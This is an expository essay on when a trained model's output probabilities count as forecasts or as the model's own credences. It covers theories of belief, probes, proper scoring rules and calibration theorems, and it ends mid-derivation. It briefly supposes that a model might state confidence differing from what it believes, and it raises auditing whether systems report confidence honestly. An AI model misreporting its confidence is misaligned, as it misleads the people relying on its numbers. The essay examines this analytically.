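# When a trained model's output numbers can be read as beliefs

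## What it means to read a model's number as a belief

Trained models are programs whose internal parameters have been adjusted to fit data. They often return numbers that look like degrees of belief. Philosophers and decision theorists call a degree of belief in a proposition a credence, and put it on a scale from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Suppose that 70 in 100 patients with a certain kind of medical record have a particular disease. A doctor gives a model one such patient's record, and the model returns 0.7 for "this patient has the disease". The doctor would naturally tell a colleague that the model is 70% sure.

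Someone who says that may mean either of two things. The forecast claim is that 0.7 is a good probability for the doctor to adopt when deciding what to do next. The credence claim is that 0.7 is the model's own credence, so that the model itself leans towards the disease but has some doubt. The difference rarely matters between human colleagues, because when a competent doctor is 70% sure, about 70% is usually a good probability for a colleague to adopt. With models, one claim can easily be true while the other is false.

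Suppose the hospital replaces the model with a printed table. A clerk has sorted past patients by kind of record, and the table lists 0.70 for this kind. The forecast claim is as true of the table as it could be of anything, but nobody would say that the table is 70% sure. Suppose also that a young doctor trained at a specialist clinic where most patients were very sick, and came away convinced that a record like this means disease 95 times in 100. She says 0.95, bets at those odds and treats patients accordingly. On nearly any theory of credence, 0.95 is her credence, but it is a bad number for anyone else to adopt.

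A mixed case, in which the number is a good forecast but doesn't guide the system's action, is more troublesome. Suppose treating a healthy patient does four times the harm of leaving an ill one untreated. At credence $p$ that the patient is ill, treating has an expected harm of $4(1-p)$ and not treating has an expected harm of $p$, so treatment is better only when $p$ is above 0.8. If a system with these priorities prints 0.7 and then prescribes treatment, it isn't basing the prescription on 0.7. The doctor can still copy the number into her notes, because it is the right forecast. But the mismatch is a problem for an auditor who wants to know whether the system reports its confidence honestly.

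### Where the numbers come from

A classifier is a model that sorts cases into classes. It first computes a logit, an unbounded score that is positive when the record favours the disease and negative when it doesn't. A fixed formula then turns the logit $x$ into a probability, $p = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. A logit of 0 becomes 0.5, and a logit of about 0.85 becomes 0.7.

Language models do the same thing on a larger scale. For every token (a word or a piece of a word) in its vocabulary, the model computes a logit that scores how well the token would continue the text so far. The softmax formula, $p_k = e^{x_k} / \sum_i e^{x_i}$, turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. To write a text, the system picks a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again.

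Training gives the logits their values. A training loss is a penalty on each example, and a common one, log loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. If the model returns 0.7 for illness and the patient turns out to be ill, the penalty is $-\ln 0.7$, about 0.36. If the patient turns out to be healthy, it is $-\ln 0.3$, about 1.20. An algorithm repeatedly shifts the parameters a little in the direction that lowers the penalty, over an enormous number of examples. For a language model, "what actually happened" is the next token in an existing text. Log loss is a proper scoring rule, which means its expected value is best when the forecast equals the true probability. This is the main reason to expect training to produce decent forecasts.

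The basic check on the forecast claim is calibration. A model is calibrated if, of the cases to which it gives probability $p$, a share $p$ turn out true. For example, about 70 in 100 of the patients given 0.7 should have the disease. A model can meet this standard without separating sick patients from healthy ones. If 20 in 100 of all the hospital's patients have the disease, a model that returns 0.2 for every patient is perfectly calibrated.

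Calibration also doesn't settle whether a model's numbers are credences. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, distinguish measuring a model's credences from eliciting calibrated probabilities from it. They cite a warning by Stephanie Lin and colleagues that a model could achieve calibration by imitating a calibrated person. The printed table on the hospital wall achieves it by even simpler means.

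With a language model there is the further complication that one patient and one question can yield several numbers, depending on where the doctor looks:

- Classifier output: the probability that a model built for the diagnosis computes from its logit for "disease".
- Token probability: the probability that a language model gives to the word "Yes" right after the question whether this patient has the disease.
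- Frequency over repeated samples: the share of yes answers when somebody puts the same question to the language model 100 times.
- Stated confidence: a probability that the language model writes out in its answer, such as "90% sure".
- Probe: the output of a small separate classifier that researchers train to read a property, here the truth of "this patient has the disease", from the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer.

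These numbers can differ for the same patient, and when they do, they can't all be the model's credence. Perhaps none of them is. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) treats credence as a latent quantity that nobody can read off the weights. An observer instead gets the distribution of answers the model generates. The paper uses credence as a standard of comparison and leaves open whether a model's actual state has the form of a credence function at all.

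### What a credence would be

There are two old, rival accounts of what a credence is. On the mentalist account, it is a real psychological state that causes behaviour together with the agent's preferences. For example, a doctor may be 0.7 confident that a patient is ill and strongly dislike harming healthy people. Both are needed to explain why she orders another test before treating the patient. If the treatment had milder side effects, she would have started it immediately with the same confidence.

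On the behaviourist account, a theorist constructs the credence from a person's choices. Suppose the doctor can choose between a bet that pays a dollar if the patient has the disease and one that pays a dollar if a ball drawn at random from an urn of 100 is red. If she bets on the patient when 60 balls are red, bets on the urn when 80 are red, and is indifferent at 70, her credence that the patient has the disease is 0.7. The prize is the same for both bets, so it doesn't matter how much she likes money.

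Leonard Savage turned this kind of trick into a theorem. He began with preferences among acts, where an act assigns an outcome to every possible state of the world. Treating a patient, for example, leads to recovery if the patient is ill and needless side effects if not. The preferences must obey some axioms. One is transitivity, which requires anyone who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. Another is the sure-thing principle, roughly that a choice between two acts should depend only on the states in which their outcomes differ. An agent whose preferences obey all the axioms chooses as if she were maximising expected utility, with a unique credence function and with utilities that are fixed except for the zero and unit of the scale. As *Decision Theory, Philosophical Perspectives* stresses, this doesn't presuppose that she has precise numbers in her head.

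The probabilities the theorem delivers need not be the agent's actual beliefs, as Katie Steele and H. Orri Stefánsson point out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* (2025). Her preferences could satisfy every axiom and have little to do with what she thinks, or some formula other than expected utility could represent the same preferences and fit her psychology better. Steele and Stefánsson still think the best explanation of such orderly preferences is usually that the theorem has uncovered what she believes and wants. That seems reasonable for people, because we have plenty of independent reasons to think they have beliefs, but whether a language model has beliefs is the question in dispute.

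### Three claims about credences in language models

Keeling and Street defend a semantic, a metaphysical and an epistemic claim. The semantic claim is that researchers who attribute credences to language models generally mean it literally. Keeling and Street reject two other readings of a sentence like "the model is 75% confident that Fincher directed *Fight Club*". The first treats it as shorthand for a fact about next-token probabilities. They reject this because researchers attribute confidence in all sorts of propositions about the world, and very few of those have the form "this token follows that text". The second treats it as shorthand for a useful probability obtained from the model, which amounts to the forecast claim. They reject this because the researchers typically say they want honest models, and an honest model would have to report a confidence it actually has. That is a fair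 point about what the researchers mean, but the doctor can still use the number as a forecast without taking any view of the model's mind.

Keeling and Street also argue that the researchers mean credence in the mentalist sense. The researchers use stated confidence and answer frequencies as evidence, whereas a behaviourist would look for consistent choices. They also hope to learn something about the model's processing, which they couldn't do from a construct derived from its choices. On this reading, a model's credence is the same kind of state as a person's, but in a different material. The simplest way to make sense of that is functionalism, the view that a state counts as a credence because of what it does in the system. A functionalist about credences can still deny that models feel anything.

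The metaphysical claim is that language models plausibly have credences, though the evidence so far is inconclusive. Keeling and Street set aside models' own reports of credences, because training teaches a model to mimic people, and people report credences. They see more promise in inferring credences as the best explanation of what a model can do. A model that navigates a simulated space by text commands and then describes the layout might rely on degrees of confidence about where things are, or on statistical patterns in language that happen to suffice.

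Probes can use a model's activations to predict better than chance whether a sentence is true, so the activations contain information about truth. But a probe would also succeed on a model that had desires about those sentences, if the strength of the desires happened to correlate with their truth. And even a belief-like mark for "true" would not be a credence, because a credence attaches a quantity to a proposition.

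The epistemic claim is the most worrying for anyone trying to interpret a model's number. Even if language models have credences, the usual measures that Keeling and Street discuss (stated confidence, repeated samples and token probabilities) may not track them. In that case, most attributions of credence in the literature would be false.

### Four standards for a belief inside a model

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) try to say what belief requires beyond information about truth in the activations. They doubt that the behaviourist approach works for language models. One can offer a model a bet, or promise to pay it by a proper scoring rule, but it can't collect the money and there is no clear sense in which it would care. However, researchers have complete access to a model's internals, which they never had with people. So Herrmann and Levinstein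 look for an internal representation that functions as a belief, and set four standards for it.

| Standard | What it requires | What would fail it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | On settled questions that the model should know about, the beliefs that a probe decodes are mostly true, or score well if they are credences | The probe decodes "Paris is the capital of France" as false, along with many sentences like it |
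| Coherence | Beliefs in related sentences fit together, and a rewording makes no difference | "This patient has the disease" comes out at 0.7 and "this patient does not have the disease" at 0.6 |
| Uniformity | The same way of decoding works across subjects | A probe works for the sizes of numbers and breaks down for the locations of cities |
| Use | The model relies on the representation, in the way one relies on a belief, to settle what it outputs | Researchers edit the representation from true to false and every answer stays the same |

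All four come in degrees, and Herrmann and Levinstein think that none is enough alone. Accuracy, for example, has already misled people. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that did very well on a set of true and false statements without negations. When Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The probes had apparently found a property that correlated with truth in the original sentences but not in the new ones. Coherence has a similar weakness, because other properties, such as being believed by most Westerners, also behave a lot like truth.

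Uniformity is partly a matter of convenience. A model that tracked truth in a different way for each subject would still have beliefs in some sense, but researchers would have a hard time finding them. Use is hard to test because a model that aims to inform and a model that aims to deceive both do better with true beliefs but use them quite differently. Knowing a belief therefore doesn't tell a researcher what output to expect.

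### The case against belief, and the replies

Herrmann and Levinstein reject the argument, which many sceptics would make, that looking for beliefs in a language model is misguided because the model only predicts the next token. They reply that this confuses what training selects for with how the trained system achieves it. Evolution selected people for reproductive success, and people still track the truth at least some of the time because it helps. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) applies the same reply to text, arguing that getting some physics right helps in predicting the next word of a physics textbook.

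Their best evidence comes from Othello-GPT, a small model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. Probes could still read off whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. When the researchers edited the model's internal representation of the board, its predicted moves changed to match.

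That result is also evidence against the idea that models merely memorise. The researchers trained the model without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, and it did just as well on those games. Adam Shai and colleagues found something even closer to credence. They trained models on sequences from a process with hidden states, and the models' activations came to encode how probable each hidden state was, given the sequence so far. Goldstein and Levinstein describe these probabilities as, in effect, the model's credences about the hidden state.

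Another objection is that a system trained only on text has no contact with the things the text is about. Goldstein and Levinstein answer that the contact can be indirect. A falling barometer represents a coming storm, though neither causes the other (a drop in air pressure causes both), and cats are among the causes of text about cats. Many current models also take in images, so the objection applies to some of them at most.

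These replies seem strong enough to show that "it only predicts text" is not a conclusive argument. They don't show that every model has a neat internal picture of the world, and Goldstein and Levinstein don't claim they do. Other researchers have found that Othello-GPT gets from positions to moves partly by using thousands of one-off rules, and that some models that learned "A is B" failed on "B is A".

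More importantly, on nearly every theory, a representation must also guide action to count as a belief, and Goldstein and Levinstein are much less sure that a model's representations do. They consider two traditions. Representationalists such as Jerry Fodor hold that to believe something is to have an internal state that represents it and plays the right causal role. For interpretationists such as Daniel Dennett, a system has beliefs if beliefs and desires best explain what it does, whatever goes on inside.

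Both have trouble with instability. A small change in the wording of a prompt can change a model's behaviour a lot, which Goldstein and Levinstein call potentially the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires. One reply is that each conversation creates a separate agent with its own beliefs. The other is that the model's beliefs and goals stay the same, but what it says differs from what it believes. This second reply needs independent evidence about what the model believes, because without it almost any inconsistency could be explained as a lie.

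Agents built on language models plan and carry out long coding tasks, which strengthens the case that the models have beliefs. But the agents' goals come from the user's prompt, and many start each session with no memory of the last. Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether the models have beliefs.

Others think the usual theories of belief already settle the question. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) says that all viable versions of interpretationism, and of the related view that a belief is a set of dispositions to act and reason, imply that language agents have beliefs and desires. Some versions might imply the same about thermometers, which is a reason to add further conditions. Eric Schwitzgebel's account also counts dispositions to have certain experiences as part of belief, so a system without experiences would lack part of what it takes to believe, however sensibly it acted.

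Newer behavioural evidence somewhat supports the view that models have beliefs. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked models 16 different questions about each of 500 cases in three domains, one of which was screening patients for chronic kidney disease. Some questions asked for a probability and others for a decision. They inferred a single degree of belief per case from one group of answers and used it to predict the other group. The predictions put the cases in the right order roughly 80% to 95% of the time for the most capable models, and much less often for weaker ones.

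So Herrmann and Levinstein were probably too pessimistic about behaviour as evidence, at least for the strongest models. Smolin and Wilder concede that a sceptic could accept all these results and still deny that the inferred number is a belief. An interpretationist would find that denial hard to maintain, but a mentalist could maintain it more easily, because a number can predict an agent's choices without being a state that causes them.

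Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, then asked repeatedly for a probability after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers was associated with which piece of reasoning the model had written. Two runs of one model on the same patient's record could therefore settle on different numbers, so each number would be, at best, the credence of a particular run rather than of the model.

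## Check what the training loss rewards the number for matching

The training loss is the first thing to look up. Some losses push a model's number towards the share of similar patients who are ill. Others push it towards a different value, and a doctor who records that number as a patient's chance of illness will be wrong even if the training went perfectly.

The Brier score is the squared gap between the model's number and the outcome, with illness counted as 1 and health as 0. If 70 in 100 patients with a given kind of record have the disease, and the model returns the same number $v$ for all of them, the average penalty is $0.7(1-v)^2 + 0.3v^2$. This equals $(v-0.7)^2 + 0.21$, which is smallest at $v = 0.7$. The remaining 0.21 comes from not knowing which patients are ill.

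With log loss, the average penalty is $-0.7\ln v - 0.3\ln(1-v)$. Its slope, $-0.7/v + 0.3/(1-v)$, is zero only where $0.7(1-v) = 0.3v$, which again means $v = 0.7$.

If an event has a 70% chance of happening, absolute error (the size of the gap between the model's number $v$ and the outcome) rewards an output of 1, not 0.7. The average error is $0.7(1-v) + 0.3v = 0.7 - 0.4v$, which is lowest at $v = 1$.

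| Number returned | Average Brier score | Average log loss | Average absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 0.30 | infinite | 0.30 |

The same thing happens at other rates. As the teaching notes *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) point out, expected absolute error is lowest for a prediction of 1 whenever the true probability is above 0.5, and for a prediction of 0 whenever it is below. A model that minimised it would return 1 both for these patients and for a group in which 99 in 100 are ill. Its "1" would mean "more likely than not", and anyone who took it for certainty would be misled.

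So absolute error isn't a proper scoring rule. Brier score and log loss are strictly proper, meaning that every forecast other than the true probability has a worse expected score (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005, *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*).

Scoring a model by its accuracy uses the zero-one score, which is proper but not strictly proper. It gives a point when the outcome the forecast favours happens. For the 70-in-100 patients, any number above 0.5 favours illness and earns the point 70% of the time, so 0.51 and 0.99 score as well as 0.7.

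A model trained on log loss may still not output the real probability of illness, so finding "log loss" in its documentation isn't enough. When a disease is rare, engineers often give ill patients extra weight so that healthy patients don't dominate the training. If each ill patient counts four times, the penalty for our group becomes $-2.8\ln v - 0.3\ln(1-v)$, and the best number is $2.8/3.1$, or about 0.90. That would be the correct probability for the group in a hospital with four times as many ill patients and the same number of healthy ones. Some classifiers also train on losses, such as the hinge loss, that don't score probabilities.

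### The curve behind every proper score

There are infinitely many proper scores, and one construction produces essentially all of them. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) traces the result back to McCarthy, who characterised the proper scores for finite sets of outcomes in 1956. Leonard Savage developed it as part of a theory of subjective probability in 1971, and Gneiting and Raftery later gave it a rigorous and much more general form. For a yes/no event, a proper score pays a forecaster who says $p$

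$S(p,1) = G(p) + (1-p)G'(p)$ if the event happens and $S(p,0) = G(p) - pG'(p)$ if it doesn't,

where $G$ is a convex function (one that curves upwards like a bowl) and $G'$ is its slope. Scores here are rewards, so higher is better.

A drawing of the bowl above the scale from 0 to 1 shows how the formula works. A forecaster who says $p$ picks the straight line that touches the bowl from below at $p$. Her reward is the line's height at 1 if the patient is ill and its height at 0 if the patient is healthy. When the true probability of illness is $q$, her average reward is the line's height at $q$. The line never rises above the bowl, so she can't average more than the bowl's height at $q$, and she gets exactly that by saying $q$. If the bowl has a straight stretch, several forecasts share one line and do equally well, which makes the score proper but not strictly proper.

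The Brier score comes from the bowl $G(p) = -p(1-p)$, and log loss comes from $G(p) = p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)$. (Both need a change of sign to turn the reward into a penalty.)

Proper scores also differ in how much weight they give to different decision thresholds. In the earlier example, treatment was better than no treatment above a probability of 0.8. Other illnesses and treatments have other thresholds, and a proper score amounts to a weighted total of the losses from acting on the forecast at every possible threshold. Gneiting and Raftery explain that the Brier score weights all thresholds equally. Log loss gives threshold $q$ the weight $1/(q(1-q))$, which is 4 at 0.5 and about 101 at 0.99.

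The choice between strictly proper losses makes no difference if a model can match the true rate everywhere. Otherwise, the model has to trade accuracy in some cases for accuracy in others, and two strictly proper losses may produce different numbers for the same patient. Log loss gives much more weight to avoiding confident mistakes in that tradeoff.

### A rule for honest people and a target for networks

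The theorem about proper scores has two uses, and much of the confusion about models' beliefs comes from running them together.

One use of a scoring rule like the Brier score is to get an honest answer from someone who already has a belief. The young doctor from the specialist clinic has a credence of 0.95 for a patient with a 70-in-100 record. If the hospital penalises her by the Brier score, she uses her own credence to calculate an expected penalty of $0.95(1-v)^2 + 0.05v^2$ for reporting $v$. This is smallest at $v = 0.95$, so she reports 0.95, and the hospital learns what she thinks but not the right number.

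Gneiting and Raftery write that a strictly proper score encourages a forecaster "to quote her true belief". They have in mind a forecaster who meets three conditions the score needs to work: she has a credence, she wants a good expected score, and she cannot change the outcome by what she says.

The other use is to fit a model to data, and here the argument doesn't assume that the model has beliefs. Suppose a network currently returns 0.5 for our kind of record. The slope of the log loss with respect to the logit is the returned probability minus the outcome. So in 100 such records, the 70 ill patients each push the logit up with a force of 0.5, and the 30 healthy ones each push it down with the same force. The total is 35 up against 15 down, so the logit rises. At 0.7, the ill patients push up with $70 \times 0.3 = 21$ and the healthy ones push down with $30 \times 0.7 = 21$, so the logit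 stops moving.

Training only adjusts a function until its outputs match conditional frequencies, meaning the share of ill patients among those whose records the model treats as alike. A network given only the patient's age will move towards the frequency of illness at each age. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) note in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* that minimising a loss can by itself produce calibrated classifiers, without a Bayesian prior (initial degrees of belief that the data revise).

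Both uses rely on the same inequality, but the probability in it is the population frequency in one and the forecaster's credence in the other. *Proper Scoring Rules* gives each its own exercise. In one, Alice has the right probability and Babur has the wrong one, and the student must explain why Alice wins in the long run. In the other, Babur is tempted to announce a probability he doesn't believe, and the student must show that he would expect a worse score if he did.

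It is a mistake, then, to argue that a network trained on a strictly proper loss has an incentive to report its credence honestly. The argument borrows its conclusion from the doctor's case and its premises from the network's. A network that gives a doctor a number in a hospital isn't even playing for a score, since scoring ended with training. (Developers can also use a scoring rule to reward a language model for the confidence it states, which brings it somewhat closer to the doctor's position.)

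If the loss pushed a number towards the frequency, we need at least two more premises to conclude that the number is the network's credence. The network must contain a state that functions as a degree of belief about the patient, and the output must express that state. Minimising the loss doesn't establish either premise, because the printed table on the hospital wall, which has no beliefs, also minimises it as long as the table has a row for every kind of record.

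The loss does offer some indirect support for reading the number as a belief. A network can't store a separate answer for every possible record, so one that does well on new records must have learned something general about the disease. Internal states that track how likely the disease is would be one good way to do that, and the models that Adam Shai and colleagues trained on sequences did develop something like them. But this is an inference about how a particular network works, and only tests of its internals or its behaviour can confirm it.

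### Why the best number is not always the one training finds

The argument so far depends on training reaching the optimum, where the model returns the true rate for every record. Real training searches a limited family of models on a finite sample, using an algorithm that makes small local improvements. The model with the lowest loss in that family may be badly miscalibrated, even when the family contains a perfectly calibrated one.

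Błasiok and colleagues illustrate this with logistic regression, a simple classifier whose logit has to be a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. Their example has a single input, which can be thought of as a blood test result. Half the patients are healthy, with results spread evenly between −3 and 1, and half are ill, with results spread evenly between −1 and 3. So everyone below −1 is healthy, everyone above 1 is ill, and at any result in between, exactly half are ill.

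The true rate of illness rises in steps from 0 to 0.5 to 1, but logistic regression can only fit a smooth S-shaped curve. The curve with the lowest log loss has a logit of about 1.45 times the test result. At a result of 0.9 it returns 0.79, although only half of the patients with that result are ill. A patient who gets 0.7 from this classifier has a result of about 0.58, and half of those patients are ill too. These outputs are wrong even though the loss was strictly proper, the data were unlimited and the optimisation was perfect.

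A model that returned 0.5 for everyone would be perfectly calibrated here, and logistic regression could represent it. But its log loss is 0.69, compared with 0.42 for the S-shaped curve, so training moves away from it. Directly optimising log loss therefore does not guarantee that logistic regression is well calibrated. Błasiok and colleagues object to the user guide of scikit-learn, a popular software library, for claiming that logistic regression is well calibrated by default because it optimises log loss.

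The outputs alone show what went wrong. Suppose someone relabels the finished classifier's outputs without looking at the blood tests again, changing every output below 0.19 to 0, every output above 0.81 to 1, and everything in between to 0.5. This restores the staircase and cuts the log loss from 0.42 to 0.35.

According to Błasiok and colleagues, for any strictly proper loss, a predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when no relabelling of its outputs lowers its expected loss. If the predictor is calibrated, 70 in 100 of the patients to whom it gives 0.7 are ill, and because the loss is proper, no other label for that group gives a lower expected loss. If it isn't calibrated, some outputs don't match the frequency of illness in their group, and replacing each of them with that frequency lowers the loss. For example, if a model gives 0.9 to a group in which 70 in 100 patients are ill,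 its average Brier score on them is 0.25, and relabelling 0.9 as 0.7 lowers the score to 0.21.

This makes calibration much easier to reach than the optimum. A model can be far from the true rates and still be calibrated, as long as remapping its output values wouldn't reduce its loss.

No real network is perfectly calibrated, so Błasiok and colleagues also prove a version with numbers in it. They allow only gradual relabellings, in which the correction for two outputs that are 0.1 apart may differ by at most 0.1. The post-processing gap is the largest amount of squared loss that such a relabelling can remove. The smooth calibration error measures miscalibration in a similarly gradual way. It is the largest average of $(y - v)\,\eta(v)$, where $y$ is the outcome, $v$ is the output, and $\eta$ can be any weighting between −1 and 1 that changes no faster than $v$ itself. Their theorem is that

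$(\text{smooth calibration error})^2 \le \text{post-processing gap} \le 2 \times (\text{smooth calibration error})$.

If a model returns 0.9 for every patient when each has a 70% chance of the outcome, its smooth calibration error is 0.2. Lowering every output by 0.2 reduces the average squared loss by 0.04, which is 0.2 squared. Conversely, if no gradual relabelling of the outputs could reduce the loss by more than 0.0001, the smooth calibration error is at most 0.01. An auditor with enough fresh cases can look for such reductions, because the search involves only one number per patient.

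If a model gives 100 patients a probability of illness near 0 and 10 of them are ill, its calibration error is only about 0.1, but its log loss grows without limit as that probability approaches 0. Błasiok and colleagues still prove a similar theorem for log loss by correcting the logit instead of the probability.

### Why large networks often come out calibrated anyway

Neural networks trained with proper losses have varied in how well calibrated they are. The small networks of the early 2000s were well calibrated, the much larger image classifiers of around 2017 were not, and many later image classifiers and language models were well calibrated again.

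Błasiok and colleagues suggest that the relabelling theorem explains it. A network can carry out a gradual relabelling of its own outputs with a few extra layers. If a relabelling would lower the loss noticeably, further training should produce it, or the engineers would add a layer and train again. A state-of-the-art network presumably already includes such easy improvements. Logistic regression can't relabel its outputs this way, because its logit would no longer be a weighted sum of the inputs.

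A bound on calibration error can be proved for an idealised kind of training, which finds the exact minimum of squared loss plus a penalty of $\lambda$ per unit of complexity. If the family of models includes every gradual relabelling of its members' outputs, and a relabelling adds at most one unit of complexity, then relabelling the trained model's outputs can reduce its squared loss by at most $\lambda$. If it could reduce the loss by more, training would have chosen the relabelled model. This largest possible reduction is the post-processing gap, and because it is at most $\lambda$, the smooth calibration error is at most $\sqrt{\lambda}$.

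The theory is also consistent with the poor calibration of classifiers in 2017. The theorem concerns the loss on new cases, but engineers trained those classifiers to fit small data sets almost perfectly. A network can have almost no loss on its training examples and still have a high loss on new cases. Newer models train on so much data that the two losses stay close together.

This is a good explanation, but Błasiok and colleagues acknowledge that the step from the theorems to real networks is heuristic. Nobody has proved that the usual training algorithm finds all the easy ways to reduce the loss. The explanation also covers only cases like those in the training data, so a hospital whose patients are sicker than the ones in that data can't rely on it.

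Even on familiar cases, a model that is calibrated on average can make large errors. Suppose a model gives a 0.7 probability of illness to equal numbers of men and women, and 55 in 100 of the men and 85 in 100 of the women are ill. The model is calibrated overall, but its number is 0.15 too high for the men and 0.15 too low for the women. Multicalibration prevents this by requiring calibration within each of a large collection of groups.

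In *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks*, Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) consider all the groups that a network with $k$ nodes (its basic computing units) could pick out. They prove that for any $\alpha > 0$, a larger network with almost the lowest squared loss possible for its size is multicalibrated for these groups to within about $\sqrt{\alpha}$, except at no more than $(k+2)/\alpha$ sizes. If the network's numbers were further off than that for some group, a network with $k+2$ more nodes could correct them and lower the loss by more than $\alpha$. The lowest possible loss is always between 0 and 1, so adding $k+2$ nodes can lower it that much at only a limited number of sizes.

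The result doesn't show whether ordinary training finds such a network, and the paper warns against concluding that fairness takes no extra work. The bound is also weak for small groups. With $\alpha = 0.01$, it permits an error of about 0.1 averaged over the whole population. For a group that makes up a tenth of the patients, that allows an average error of about 1 within the group, which is the largest error a probability can have, so the bound guarantees nothing for that group.

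### Calibration without knowledge

A model can pass all these checks and be very well calibrated, yet its outputs may contain almost no information about the disease, as with the model that returns the hospital's overall rate of 0.2 for every patient. Weather forecasters have long used the historical average as a reference forecast, and Gneiting and Raftery note that such forecasts are calibrated by construction.

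Foster and Hart (2023) compare two forecasters in a place where it rains every other day. The first alternates between 100% and 0% and is always right, while the second says 50% every day. Both are perfectly calibrated, but they differ in refinement, which measures how mixed the outcomes are among days that got the same forecast. The Brier score is the sum of the calibration error and the refinement score, so it is 0 for the first forecaster and 0.25 for the second. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) gives the same decomposition for every proper score.

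In the hospital, the model that always says 0.2 has a Brier score of 0.16, all of it refinement. Now suppose that a fifth of the patients have records of a kind for which 70 in 100 patients are ill, and that 7.5 in 100 of the other patients are ill, which keeps the overall rate at 20 in 100. A model that returns 0.7 for the first group and 0.075 for the second is just as well calibrated, but its Brier score is about 0.10. An evaluator should therefore ask for the loss as well as the calibration error.

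The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld argued in 1985 that calibration is a bad thing to reward. A score based only on calibration is improper over a finite run of cases, because it gives forecasters a reason to throw information away. Suppose a doctor sees ten patients with a true probability of 0.7 and ten with 0.3. If she forecasts those probabilities, chance can still make the observed frequencies differ from them, and the expected squared difference is 0.021 in each group. If she forecasts 0.5 for all twenty, they form one larger group whose frequency varies less, and the expected squared difference falls to 0.0105. The vaguer forecast therefore gets the better calibration score, even though its expected Brier score is worse (0.25 instead of 0.21).

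He also thought that long-run calibration couldn't settle which of two forecasters to believe. Dawid had proved in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* that a coherent Bayesian, someone whose credences obey the laws of probability and who updates them on the evidence, expects to be well calibrated. Two such forecasters may disagree about almost every patient, yet each will be practically certain that her own numbers will prove well calibrated in the long run. Her certainty therefore gives no one else a reason to prefer her forecasts.

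A good track record isn't safe evidence either, even if it is long and the events are hard to predict, as Foster and Vohra showed in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998). They treat forecasting as a game against an opponent who chooses the weather. If the forecaster follows a fixed method, the opponent can make it rain whenever the forecast is below 0.5 and keep it dry otherwise, so the forecasts will be badly calibrated. But if the forecaster can choose her forecasts partly at random, she can get as close to calibration as she likes against any sequence.

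Her method requires no knowledge of the weather. In a simple version, she uses only the forecasts 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and records how often it rained after each. A forecast of 0 can't have been too high and a forecast of 1 can't have been too low, so somewhere on the scale there is either a forecast that has been right so far or a pair of neighbours, of which the lower has been too low and the higher too high. If there is only such a pair, she picks between the two at random. The opponent has to choose the weather without knowing her pick. If she sets the odds properly, the expected worsening of one forecast's record roughly cancels the expected improvement in the other's, whether or not it rains. Over time her errors become negligible as a share of the days, up to the width of the scale's steps.

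Her forecasts still have some value. Foster and Hart prove that calibrated forecasts are also calibrated by the standards of every bounded proper score (they exclude log loss, which is unbounded), and that the calibration error, measured by the score that fits a particular decision, equals the regret of someone who acts on the forecasts. In the long run, someone who takes an umbrella whenever she says 0.6 or more couldn't have done noticeably better by responding to her numbers differently. The forecast claim therefore holds in a modest form, even though she has no opinion about the weather.

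Expertise and calibration can even come from different people. Foster and Hart describe a procedure called calibeating, which replaces each of an expert's forecasts with the frequency of the event on the past occasions when the expert gave the same forecast. A clerk could do this for the young doctor by keeping a record of her forecasts and their outcomes. When she says 0.95, he looks up how many of her earlier 0.95 patients turned out to be ill, finds that it was 70 in 100, and writes down 0.7. The clerk calibrates her forecasts without any medical knowledge of his own, and her credence is still 0.95.

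Engineers often do the clerk's job for models. After training a classifier, they fit a simple correction to its outputs on held-out cases, usually by minimising log loss again. The corrected number is often the better forecast, and a doctor should generally prefer it. But the network never receives the correction, so if it has a credence about the patient, the corrected 0.7 is not that credence, just as the clerk's 0.7 is not the doctor's.

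## Check whether the output layer fixes the number at all

Suppose two engineers train separate networks on the same hospital records with the same loss, and both networks reach the lowest possible loss. If both must then return 0.7 for our patient, the number is identified, meaning that the training objective and the data fix it uniquely. If one network could return 0.7 and the other 0.95 with no difference in loss, each number is an accident of its training run, and a doctor has no reason to treat it as a forecast or a credence. Whether the number is identified depends largely on the output head, the last part of the model, which turns its internal state into the number people read.

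### Links between scores and probabilities

Most heads first compute an unbounded score. A link function $\psi$ maps each probability to a score, and the head applies the inverse, $\psi^{-1}$, to turn its score into a probability. The sigmoid formula from the first section is the inverse of the link $\psi(p) = \ln(p/(1-p))$. *Composite Binary Losses* (Reid and Williamson, 2009) studies losses that combine a loss on probabilities with such a link. If the loss is strictly proper and the link is invertible, so that no two probabilities share a score, then the only best score for the 70-in-100 patients is $\psi(0.7)$. The inverse link turns that score back into 0.7, so the number is identified.

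The engineer can't choose the link freely after training. Suppose a loss charges $\phi(v)$ for a score of $v$ when the patient is ill and $\phi(-v)$ when the patient is healthy. If a share $p$ of the patients are ill, the average loss is $p\,\phi(v) + (1-p)\,\phi(-v)$. Setting its slope to zero and solving for $p$ gives

$p = \dfrac{\phi'(-v)}{\phi'(-v) + \phi'(v)}$,

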